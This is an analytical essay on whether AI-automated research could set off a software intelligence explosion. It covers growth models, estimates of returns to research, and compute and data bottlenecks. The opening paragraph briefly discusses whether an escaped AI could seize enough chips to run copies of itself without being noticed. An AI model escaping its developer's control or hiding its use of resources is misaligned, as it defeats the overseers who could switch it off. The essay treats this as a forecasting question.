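Carmack's doubt that a large AI could spread across the internet is still partly justified. A model that uses a trillion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) for each token needs at least a terabyte of memory at one byte per parameter. No phone has that much, and it would take at least five Jalapeño chips, with 232 gigabytes each, to hold the model. Many existing large servers could each run a single copy, but hundreds of thousands of copies need a site on the scale of Anthropic's main campus in Indiana, which had about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. An escaped AI would have trouble taking over that much capacity without anyone noticing the missing chips and the electricity use.

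An intelligence explosion through software doesn't require an AI to escape, however, and the AI's developer has a strong commercial reason to use it to help develop its successor. The small number of suitable sites therefore makes escape harder but does little to slow research that the developer wants. It also means that a few companies could stop the process by reassigning or switching off their own machines, if they chose to.

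This concentration may not last for any given level of ability. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a consumer GPU trail the leading models by a year or less. The comparison uses measures such as science questions and users' ratings of chatbots, so a small model that has caught up on those may still be much worse at long research projects. A home computer could also run only a few copies of it, while a large developer could run hundreds of thousands.

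## Whether software improvement can accelerate by itself

A company that ran hundreds of thousands of AI researchers on existing chips would probably improve its software faster. For an intelligence explosion, progress would have to keep speeding up even as the easy improvements ran out and the remaining ones got harder. Economists who study research have a simple model for weighing the speedup against the growing difficulty. In its simplest version, AI already does all software research and always has enough chips for its experiments.

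### More researchers against harder problems

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, explains the idea with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to double the efficiency of AI software, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. In this case, progress slows down because the work triples with each doubling while the workforce only doubles.

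Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers, so two researchers finish it in a month and a half. If the third takes four and a half papers, four researchers finish it in just over a month. Ideas are still getting harder to find, but the workforce is growing faster than the difficulty. Progress speeds up as long as each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before.

### The growth model

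Let A be the efficiency of the software and E the research effort, meaning the number of researchers at work. The model is then

growth rate of A = c × E^λ × A^(−β)

The constant c sets the starting speed. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help when they work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast, because some of them duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, ideas never get harder to find, and if β is 1, the same team progresses half as fast after each doubling of efficiency.

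With a fixed stock of chips, doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the number of AI researchers that the chips can run. E is then proportional to A, and putting A in its place gives

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves. Researchers usually express this as a ratio, the *returns to research*:

r = λ ÷ β

The parameter r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles once. If a field has used 1,000 researcher-years and r is 2, another 1,000 would double efficiency twice. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. If r is exactly 1, efficiency keeps doubling at regular intervals.

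Each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. If λ is 1, this factor equals 2^(1/r − 1). The table below shows the results if the first doubling takes one month and software has no upper limit.

| | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the one before | 0.89 times | The same | 1.35 times |
| Fifth doubling | 0.6 months | 1 month | 3.3 months |
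| Tenth doubling | 0.35 months | 1 month | 14.5 months |
| All ten doublings | 6.3 months | 10 months | 53 months |

Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times as efficient. They take about half a year if r is 1.2 and nearly four and a half years if r is 0.7. If r stayed at 1.2, the doublings would get so short that infinitely many would fit into about nine months. No real process could do that, so r must fall at some point, and how much software improves depends on when that happens.

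Even if r is below 1, software could improve very fast before progress slows. Forethought calculates that if AI could already do all AI research, r were 0.7 and the first doubling took one month, software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year. It compares this very roughly with the current yearly gain from software, better chips and higher spending combined.

### Estimating r from past research

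Nobody has to wait for automated research to estimate r, because people have been improving software for decades. When efficiency improves at a steady rate while the number of researchers grows, the extra researchers must be just making up for the harder problems. In the model, this means that λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. Rearranging gives

r = growth rate of software efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

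If efficiency doubles every year and the number of researchers doubles every two years, r is 2.

Forethought relies most on image recognition, where Epoch AI found that the computation needed to train a program to a given standard halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch AI estimated an r of 1.4 for image recognition, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4, using the number of researchers as the measure of effort. Its central estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a mathematical method for finding the best plan within fixed limits), 1.6 for programs that learn by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

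Forethought also made a cruder estimate for algorithms of all kinds. The typical algorithm for large problems improved by 28 percent a year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 percent a year, which gives an r of about 4. Forethought advises treating this estimate with great caution, since most of those people were not trying to improve algorithms. Nearly half of the types of algorithm hardly improved.

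These figures count only gains in efficiency. Developers also make AI more capable, for example with training methods that turn a predictor of internet text into a useful assistant. Forethought therefore raised its estimate of the current r to between 1 and 4. It then lowered the estimate to between 0.5 and 2 for a world where the stock of chips stops growing, because past researchers had more chips to work with every year.

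Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, turned these adjustments into a chain of numbers.

| Step | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition data | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Further gains come after the main training | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware to invent new methods for | 1.7 |
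| Returns get worse before AI can do all the research | 1.2 |

Only the 1.4 comes directly from data on research effort and its results. The upward adjustments multiply it by nearly 3 and the downward ones divide it by a little more than 3, which leaves a central estimate of 1.2. Davidson and Houlden divide and multiply this by three to get a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They conclude that there is about a 60 percent chance that software progress would accelerate at first. That chance follows from the range they chose, because 58 percent of it lies above 1 on the logarithmic scale they used. Small changes to two of the adjustments could move the central estimate below 1.

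As a check, they also estimated r without the gains in capability, which are the hardest to measure, and got about 1 to 2. The case for acceleration therefore does not depend entirely on measuring those gains.

### How fast software is improving now

Data on image recognition may be a poor guide to the language models that AI companies now build. An Epoch AI newsletter post on software progress collects estimates of how much the computation needed to train a language model to a given ability falls each year. Two of them put the reduction at about threefold a year, another at sixfold, and a fourth, by the researcher Aaron Scher, at 16-fold. Scher has also raised the possibility of 60-fold for models that catch up with an ability that others had already reached. The post's own guess is tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold.

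Calculating r from these figures also requires the growth rate of research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates this at about 2.4-fold a year, based on the number of staff at leading AI companies. The next table divides the logarithm of each yearly gain by the logarithm of that growth. The last column uses the earlier assumptions that λ is 1 and the first doubling takes one month.

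| Yearly gain in efficiency | r | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (low end of Epoch AI's range) | 0.8 | 24 months |
| 3-fold | 1.3 | 5.6 months |
| 6-fold | 2.1 | 3.2 months |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI's guess) | 2.7 | 2.8 months |
| 16-fold | 3.2 | 2.6 months |
| 60-fold | 4.8 | 2.4 months |

In this model, software accelerates by itself if its efficiency has been growing faster than the number of researchers, so the threshold is a gain of about 2.4-fold a year. All the central estimates are above that threshold, but some of their margins of error extend below it. The disagreement between threefold and 60-fold changes the time for ten doublings by only about three months, whereas the difference between twofold and threefold changes it by a year and a half.

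There are good reasons to think the table overstates r. Most of the estimates come from comparing a few published models, and outsiders often have to guess how much training those models received. Some small models are efficient because of distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one. Distillation reduces the compute needed for an existing ability, but somebody must train the large model first, and distillation doesn't produce a model better than the best one so far.

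A more serious problem is that some improvements become more valuable as training runs get larger. Epoch AI describes an experiment that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a small training run and 26 times as efficient in a run with 30 times as much computation, though the transformer itself had not been improved. If developers keep making their training runs larger, a few old inventions can therefore produce steady efficiency gains that appear to come from new ones.

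Tadepalli cites an estimate from the same research that software became 6,930 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose value depends on scale account for a factor of about 2,700, and everything else accounts for about 2.6. That smaller gain works out to about 9 percent a year over the 11 years, which corresponds to an r of 0.1. With returns that low, a software loop would stall almost immediately.

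An r of 0.1 is probably too low for a company with a fixed but very large stock of chips, because it could still invent methods that work well at the scale it already has. The estimate also extrapolates from tiny experiments to runs 100,000 times as large. Those experiments did not test improvements in training data, which may account for much of the recent progress. The Epoch AI post concludes that an explosion through software is less likely than its author had thought, but does not rule it out, and gives about a 15 percent chance of a 100,000-fold gain from software in a single year.

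### From r to years of progress

Davidson and Houlden used their estimate of r to simulate what would happen after AI took over all the research at an AI company. They assumed the company could replace each human researcher with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Based partly on small surveys of AI researchers, they estimated that this would make software progress about eight times as fast at first, with a range from 2 to 32. They assumed software had been doubling about every three months, counting a gain in ability as a doubling if it was as useful as twice as many copies. An eightfold speed-up would shorten that to about 11 days.

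They found a chance of about 60 percent that more than three years of AI progress would fit into less than one year, and about 20 percent that more than ten years would. A year of progress here means the recent yearly gain from software and compute together, roughly a tenfold rise in effective compute. Three years separated GPT-2, which mostly produced rambling text, from the first ChatGPT. The simulation held compute constant, and they attributed half of recent progress to software, so three years of overall progress required six years' worth of software improvements.

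The result depends as much on the initial speed-up as on r. If software doubled every 11 days for a year without accelerating, it would double about 32 times. That is eight years of software progress at the old pace, or four years of overall progress. So if the initial speed-up really was eightfold, an r of exactly 1 would be enough to produce the outcome to which Davidson and Houlden give a 60 percent chance.

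Progress also accelerates less in their model than in the worked example, where λ is 1. They assumed that adding researchers speeds up progress much less than proportionally, partly because the researchers share a fixed amount of compute for experiments. With their central values, doubling the researchers makes progress only 1.23 times as fast. With r at 1.2, each software doubling then takes 0.97 times as long as the last, compared with 0.89 in the worked example.

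The simulation also sets a ceiling on how far software can improve. Davidson and Houlden estimated that the first AI able to do all AI research would take about 10,000 times as much computation to train as a human brain performs in 30 years of learning. They thought software could close that gap and then go further, because a brain learns from limited data and has to grow from instructions that fit into the human genome. They put the ceiling 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the starting point and acknowledged that much of this is guesswork. In the simulation, r falls steadily to zero as software approaches the ceiling. Starting from 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the distance. Progress in the central case therefore speeds up briefly and then slows down, with most of the possible improvement still to come.

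### The time it takes to train a model

An improvement in training methods doesn't help AI researchers until somebody has trained a new model with it. This is why Forethought gives the software loop a delay of about three months. In the worked example with an r of 1.2, ten doublings take 6.3 months, which is only enough time for two three-month training runs. If AI could improve only by training a complete new model each time, there could be no more than four generations a year.

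Four generations a year could still bring a lot of progress if each was much better than the last. Developers can also improve a model without a long training run by giving it better instructions, connecting it to better tools or training it briefly on a particular skill.

Companies can also shorten their training runs. Forethought gives the example of a two-month run and a 30-fold gain in training efficiency. A company could use a factor of three to cut the run to about 20 days and the remaining factor of ten to make the model more capable. The length of a run is partly a business decision, and a company whose models went out of date within weeks would have a strong reason to finish sooner. If the first run took three months and each later run took half as long as the one before, the company could complete any number of runs within six months.

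Efficiency gains used to shorten training runs can't also be used to make models better. Davidson and Houlden tested how much this matters by requiring training time to halve whenever the pace of software progress doubled. With this requirement, the pace in a typical accelerating case doubled after every six doublings of software instead of every five. Their main results changed by at most two percentage points. The test assumes that developers can always use efficiency gains to shorten training. If the best models still took months to train regardless of the method, the delay would slow the feedback loop much more.

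### Thorstad's case against accelerating growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that growth of this kind could last, and argues against the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks this extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that its defenders have offered very little. For example, David Chalmers pointed to the difference between the computing pioneer Alan Turing and an average person to support the idea that more intelligent designers always build proportionately better systems. Thorstad answers that one example from the earliest days of computing is weak evidence about the returns to later research.

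Thorstad's main argument is that ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish to catch go first. For every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Moore's Law continued from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry kept adding researchers as their productivity fell 18-fold. Thorstad says replacing human researchers with AI would not help, because the difficulty lies in the problem itself.

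The growth model already includes this effect as β, and the chip industry is a poor example for Thorstad's argument. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research productivity fell 18-fold, which is a little more than four halvings. Productivity therefore halved about once for every five doublings of the transistor count, so β was about 0.2. If λ is 1, r was about 5, in line with Forethought's separate estimate for hardware. There was no explosion because better chips did not produce more chip researchers.

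Drug research is better evidence for Thorstad's view, because its productivity collapsed without a comparable improvement in drugs. Davidson and Houlden accept that returns diminish faster in most fields than they have in software. In their last adjustment, they reduce r from 1.7 to 1.2 to allow for the possibility that software will become more like those fields.

Thorstad is also right that fast growth is weak evidence of how long it will last. The world's population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 extended the trend to an infinite population in 2026. A software explosion would end too, but perhaps only after a large jump in ability. In Davidson and Houlden's simulations, growth slows long before reaching infinity, but effective compute still often rises a thousandfold within a year. Most of the physical limits Thorstad lists, such as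 the heat chips produce and the size of atoms, apply to hardware and would not stop software for existing chips from improving.

He also objects that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. For example, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess ratings, and few people would say that computers have become 33 million times more intelligent since 1972 because their chips have 33 million times as many transistors. Measuring progress by the number of AI researchers avoids this problem, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many copies. Chess ratings are also logarithmic, so each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by ten. Still, the objection is fair when applied to any estimate that converts gains in ability into a number of copies, as Davidson and Houlden do when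 they double r from 1.4 to 2.8.

Thorstad's demand for strong evidence applies to both sides of the argument about hardware. The data do not establish that r is above 1, so nobody should be confident that software alone could drive an explosion. People who rule out such an explosion are claiming that r is below 1 or soon will be, and the data do not establish that either.

### Why efficiency may not be enough

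Amdahl's law applies to software research too, and Thorstad warns that a single bottleneck could slow the whole process. The simple growth model rules out one such bottleneck by assuming that AI can do every research task. Tadepalli drops this assumption. He points out that in the simple model, enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The model also implies that enough copies of a mediocre AI could replace a brilliant one.

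Tadepalli distinguishes *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from *efficiency*, how much useful work each unit of compute does on those tasks. He shows that with a fixed number of chips and people, capability and efficiency must both improve fast enough for software progress to keep accelerating, and that faster improvement in one cannot make up for slow improvement in the other.

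If only efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck. Suppose AI can do 90 percent of research tasks in unlimited amounts, and the human researchers all move to the remaining 10 percent. Each of those tasks then gets ten times as much human attention. If every task is indispensable, research becomes at most ten times as productive. Tadepalli's central assumption is that extra work on some tasks can partly make up for too little on others, which raises the limit to about 370 times. The limit rises further only when AI learns to do more of the tasks. If only capability improves, the same number of AI workers must spread themselves over more and more tasks, and their total output stops growing.

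Each condition has its own version of r, and both must be above 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli combined four estimates of how quickly AI is becoming cheaper at a fixed level of performance. He prioritized the cost of running a model, because that determines how many AI researchers a company can run. The combined figure is about 2.5-fold a year, only slightly more than the 2.4-fold growth in research staff. This gives an r of 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52.

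For capability, Tadepalli used data from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, on the longest tasks that leading models complete half the time. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. The length of the longest tasks has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of the growth to software. He estimated from the distribution of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. The resulting r is 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. This estimate treats METR's 96 tasks as a fair sample of AI research, but they may not include anything like choosing a research direction or judging a surprising result.

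Tadepalli then drew random values for all his inputs from their ranges 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49 percent of the draws. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the ranges reflect disagreement between published estimates and the data come from a period when people still did most of the research. He puts more trust in the finding that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of draws. An explosion occurred in none of the draws with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85 percent of those with the fastest fifth. At his central estimate, software progress would stop accelerating if the efficiency returns were only about 6 percent lower.

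In the model, AI never takes over the last human tasks, so the model fits the years before full automation better than the period after it. It also treats AI that surpasses the best human researchers at a task as merely more efficient at it, although one very good choice of research direction might be worth more than any number of ordinary ones. And all the compute in the model goes into running AI researchers, so a shortage of chips for experiments never slows an explosion.

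## Whether software research would stall without more chips

AIs doing research would need chips to run their experiments as well as to run themselves. Many people who doubt that software alone could drive an intelligence explosion give this as their main reason. An older and more general argument is that a program on a fixed computer soon runs out of ways to improve itself.

### Benthall's reply to Bostrom

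In Bostrom's equation, the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals optimisation power, the effort that goes into improving the system, divided by recalcitrance, its resistance to improvement. If a machine devotes a fixed share of its intelligence to improving itself and recalcitrance stays constant, its intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, objects that recalcitrance may grow as well. If effort and recalcitrance both double whenever intelligence doubles, their ratio stays the same, and the machine gains the same amount of intelligence every year, though that amount might still be large.

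Benthall judges whether recalcitrance would grow by looking at prediction, which he considers part of intelligence in any field. He models a predictor that uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs. The predictor starts with a probability, called a prior, for each hypothesis and raises or lowers it according to how well the hypothesis fits the data.

Such a predictor can apply the formula more accurately only until it applies it perfectly. It can find faster ways to calculate, but only up to the limit of its hardware. It can't improve its prior by thinking, because the prior is by definition whatever it believed before it saw any data. It can collect better data, and Benthall sees no fixed limit to that, but it has to interact with the world to get it. He concludes that better algorithms soon stop helping, and that a machine trying to predict better would mainly need faster hardware and better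 data. Both may get harder to obtain as the machine uses up the easy sources. Benthall admits that the argument isn't decisive, but he thinks people worried about AI should focus on questions such as who may collect and store data.

He is right that algorithms have a limit, but he doesn't show that existing programs are near it. Perfect Bayesian calculation would take impossibly long for most real problems, because there are too many hypotheses to check. Practical programs therefore approximate, and some approximations are far better than others. At the pace Epoch AI estimated for image recognition, the computation needed for the same performance falls about 10,000-fold in a decade.

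Benthall's treatment of the prior is also too strict. A learning program's design is a kind of prior because it determines which patterns the program picks up easily. Engineers have often found better designs by trying them out, and an AI could do the same. Benthall could classify these trials as learning from data, but the improvement he ruled out in his argument about priors would still be possible.

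The step from prediction to intelligence in general is even weaker. Some problems need no new information about the world. A chess program that knows the rules can become much stronger by playing against itself, and a mathematician can prove a theorem by reasoning alone. AI research does need new information, because nobody can tell by reasoning alone whether a new training method will work, but a company can find out in its own data centre. Much of the data that Benthall's machine would need for AI research would therefore come from experiments, which use chips.

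### How a shortage of experiments limits research

Suppose an AI worker proposes a change to how a model learns. To test it, a company trains one model with the change and one without. If each training run uses 1,000 chips for a day, a company with 100,000 chips for experiments can test 50 ideas a day. Half a million AI workers could propose more than that. They could choose the 50 most promising ideas, but at some point choosing more carefully would help little. As the easy improvements ran out, the company would also need more tests to find each new improvement.

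Economists often describe two inputs of this kind with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

F = [w × K^ρ + (1 − w) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

F is the speed of research, K is the compute available for experiments, and L is the amount of thinking. All three equal 1 today. The weight w measures how much experiments matter compared with thinking. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how well one input can replace the other.

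The speed of research is a kind of average of the two inputs. The higher σ is, the more thinking can make up for a lack of experiments. When σ is low, the average stays close to the scarcer input. At zero, the scarcer input alone sets the speed, just as a bicycle factory that has run out of wheels can't build more bicycles with extra frames. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^w × L^(1−w), and research has no maximum speed.

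If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as the amount of thinking grows. With K fixed at 1, only the weight of experiments is left, and the maximum speed is

maximum F = (1/w)^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

With equal weights, 1/w is 2. An elasticity of 0.5 makes the exponent 1, so unlimited thinking can make research at most 2 times faster. An elasticity of 0.8 makes the exponent 4, so the maximum is 16 times faster. The table shows how quickly research approaches these limits.

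| Thinking compared with today | Speed if σ = 0.5 | Speed if σ = 0.8 | Speed if σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 8.3 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 times | 2.0 | 14 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 16 | No ceiling |

If experiments had a weight of two thirds instead of a half, the ceilings would fall to 1.5 and about 5.

Software progress would slow even with research running at its maximum speed, because ideas keep getting harder to find. Suppose software efficiency would take three months to double at today's speed of research, and each doubling takes 1.8 times as much research as the one before (as in the earlier example with an r of 1.2). If research suddenly ran 16 times faster, the first doubling would take less than six days. The first five doublings, a 32-fold gain, would take about four months, and the next five would take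 six years. Hardware would eventually stop this explosion, but only after people had had to cope with four months of very fast progress.

If research could run only twice as fast, the first five doublings would take two years and eight months. They would take 15 months at a steady three months per doubling, which Davidson and Houlden took to be the recent pace. So with an elasticity of 0.5, an unlimited supply of AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would not keep up with recent progress, and the second premise of the hardware argument would be true in its strongest form.

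### What the companies' spending suggests

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that whether progress can keep accelerating in the growth model also depends on the elasticity. If the elasticity is above 1, thinking can replace experiments, and r only has to be above 1. If it is exactly 1 and the weights are equal, r has to be above 2. If it is below 1, lasting acceleration is possible only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case, human researchers could set off an explosion without AI doing any of the research, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

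They then tried to estimate the elasticity from what AI companies buy. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If compute can easily replace thinking, a company should respond by spending a growing share of its research budget on compute. If each is of little use without the other, the company should spend a growing share on researchers, who would otherwise become the bottleneck.

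Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024, and DeepSeek in 2023 and 2024. They report 27 observations, each for one company in one year, but these date ranges cover only 25.

The baseline calculation measures research compute in arithmetic operations and gives an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that thinking can replace compute very easily. The alternative calculation measures compute in near-frontier experiments, meaning training runs about as large as the company's biggest, and gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra thinking achieves nothing unless the company can also run more large experiments.

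The same purchases support opposite conclusions because the two prices moved in opposite directions. An arithmetic operation became much cheaper relative to a researcher, and companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, which is what we would expect if compute can replace thinking. But the largest training runs grew so fast that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher. If companies spent a growing share of their budgets on experiments even as the price rose, they probably can't replace those experiments with more thinking.

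Whitfill and Wu see an argument for each version. The baseline has better data. The argument for the other version is that accounting for the size of the largest training runs changed the result enormously, which should not have happened if the baseline were correct.

The data are too weak to settle the matter. Outsiders don't know how much compute the companies spent on research each year, so Whitfill and Wu took one press report, which put OpenAI's research compute at a third of its training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. They acknowledge that this assumes the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, but the alternative calculation depends on that number. Their staff counts include people who do no research, and they estimated much of the pay data from sources such as job advertisements. The data also cover only four companies, all of which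 were rapidly scaling up their training, so the effect of prices is hard to separate from everything else that was changing.

An experiment inside a company could provide better evidence. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive and suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute. They say using AI workers instead of human ones would cost less. Their cheapest suggestion is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

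The survey would probably be too crude to measure the elasticity, because no manager could distinguish the speedups from doubling only the researchers. With equal weights, research would be 1.33 times faster if the elasticity is 0.5, 1.39 times if it is 0.8 and 1.41 times if it is 1. The differences would be clearer with a hundred times as much thinking, which would make research about 2, 5 and 10 times faster, respectively. A company can't hire a hundred times as many people for a trial, but it might be able to run a hundred times as many AI workers on one project for a few weeks.

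### Innovations that pay only at large scale

The better small experiments predict what will work in large training runs, the less reason there is to count only near-frontier experiments. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), the source of the earlier comparison between the transformer and an older design, also tested a series of smaller improvements made to the transformer since 2017. Most of them raised efficiency by less than a factor of two. Even with other researchers' estimates for innovations it did not test, the paper could account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scale. An earlier estimate had put the gain for language models as a whole between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold.

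Most of the gap closes at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their results to the training runs of 2023 and got a 3,360-fold gain, about half the figure that Tadepalli cites from the same research. Two innovations, the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, account for 1,309-fold of that gain.

Small experiments have misled researchers about how to balance model size against training text. In 2020, a team used small models to work out how a developer should divide a larger budget between the two. In 2022, another team found that large models needed much more text than the 2020 method gave them. The two methods work about equally well at the sizes the first team tested, but the older one wastes more compute as models grow. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some innovations might make small models worse but large ones better. A company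 that could run only small experiments would discard those innovations.

Other results in the same research support the use of small experiments. The improvements since 2017 helped about equally at every size tested, so a small trial would have been a fair test of them. A small trial would have understated the transformer's value but still shown that it was a large improvement.

The effects of scale also complicate estimates of r. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates software progress from test results. Its main method assumes that an improvement is worth the same at every scale, and the paper leaves testing this to future work. In an article for Forethought about data, Davidson accepts that innovations that work better at larger scale could "very plausibly block" a software explosion. He says r would be half as large if algorithms would have improved only half as fast with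 a fixed amount of training compute.

Davidson and Houlden had already reduced r from 3 to 1.7 to allow for something similar. Taken at face value, the results of Gundlach and colleagues gave the much lower r of 0.1 mentioned earlier, but they also suggest that a new invention could make training much more efficient without more chips. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a company still using the older design at the scale of 2023 could have made its training hundreds of times as efficient by switching to the transformer.

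The figure of hundreds depends on the same long extrapolation from tiny experiments. The research also stops at 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length, so it may not describe current progress well.

### Davidson's replies

Davidson considers the need for experiments one of the strongest objections to a software explosion, and he answers it in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Epoch AI had illustrated the objection with an estimated elasticity of substitution of about 0.7 between labour and machinery in American manufacturing. With equal weights on the two inputs, that elasticity would limit AI research to about five times its present speed. Estimates from across the economy imply limits between about 2 and 100 times the present speed.

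These estimates come from studies in which the ratio of labour to machinery typically varies by about a factor of two. An intelligence explosion would increase the amount of thinking by several orders of magnitude while the chips stayed the same, and nobody has tested the formula over such a range. This is a good reason to distrust any specific estimate of the ceiling, though there may still be one.

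Davidson also points out that substitution gets easier over time. A factory that suddenly gets twice as many workers can't use them well until it has reorganised. Long-run estimates of the elasticity of substitution are close to 1. He thinks AI workers could reorganise research in days or weeks, but if reorganising means trying out new ways of working, it will take some experiments too.

The economic estimates describe the effect of adding workers to a company, but AI workers might also become smarter and faster. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as a company's best employee instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times. If that is right, the manufacturing ceiling of five is too low, because better researchers alone would exceed it. However, the survey is weak evidence because it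 had only eight respondents, who were guessing about a hypothetical workforce.

Davidson doubts that the ceiling could be below 10 and is sceptical even of 30. He argues that a company with unlimited thinking could run smaller experiments, design them better, stop failing ones early and make every part of its code more efficient. A washing-machine factory has no obvious equivalent to a smaller experiment. He concedes that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling, and no measurement rules one out.

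His most important reply is that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and also twice as many experiments at a given level of ability. In the production function, K and L then double together, so F doubles whatever the elasticity. The ceiling disappears, and acceleration again depends only on whether r is above 1.

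Critics answer that researchers want to improve the best current model, not last year's. If a useful experiment has to be a fixed fraction of the size of the largest training run, a fixed stock of chips allows the same number of experiments however efficient the software becomes. More efficient software only makes each experiment produce a better model.

Davidson replies that researchers may be able to learn from ever smaller experiments, and cites the past decade as evidence. Training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell, yet algorithms kept improving. Two things weaken this evidence. An individual company could have kept running many large experiments by buying chips as fast as its models grew. And much of the measured improvement may have come from using older inventions at larger scale, which would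 have continued even if a shortage of large experiments had been delaying new inventions.

Some of the history counts against a low elasticity if K means raw compute. Gundlach and colleagues report that the compute used to train language models grew by about seven orders of magnitude in roughly a decade, while the number of researchers grew far less. If the elasticity were low, researchers would by now be so scarce relative to compute that more compute would be almost worthless to a company, yet companies keep buying it. Critics can avoid this problem only by measuring K in near-frontier experiments. The strongest version of the hardware argument therefore depends on the claim that useful experiments must stay large.

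Davidson's last reply is that AI can improve by many routes, such as better use of a finished model, and that a compute shortage would have to block all of them to stop progress. This is a good reason to expect some progress with a fixed supply of chips, though a route that needs few experiments might still stop producing gains early.

Davidson expects an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1. He thinks it matters little where in that range the value falls until the amount of thinking has grown about 100,000-fold, but this seems to understate the difference. With equal weights, a thousandfold increase in thinking makes research 10 times faster at the bottom of the range and 32 times faster at the top. Overall, he gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in less than a year.

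### Data, people and company decisions

Software research could also stall for lack of data, which Benthall named as a limit alongside hardware. Current models learn largely from what people have written or demonstrated, and Davidson, in his article on data for Forethought, expects this to slow an explosion. An AI that is already better than human experts can't learn much more from them, so it must produce better examples itself, for instance by thinking about a problem for longer. It would also know its own new inventions less well than older ones. Models understand the transformer partly because people have written millions of explanations and programs that use it, and a new invention would come with no such material.

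Davidson thinks these problems might make every step take 50 percent longer without preventing acceleration. Steps of 4, 3 and 2¼ months would become 6, 4½ and about 3½ months. This assumes the slowdown stays at 50 percent. If good data get harder to make at each new level, later steps could take longer than earlier ones.

People could also be the bottleneck, as in Tadepalli's model, while AI can't do some research tasks. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, doubts that AI will learn them all soon. In *State of play of AI progress*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, he describes AI research as messy work that relies on looking through data, building intuitions and sometimes gambling on a large training run. He and his colleagues once found that a small set of instruction-following examples also improved a model's mathematics, which he calls a lucky find. He thinks AI is better suited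 to rapid trial and error with a clear score to improve.

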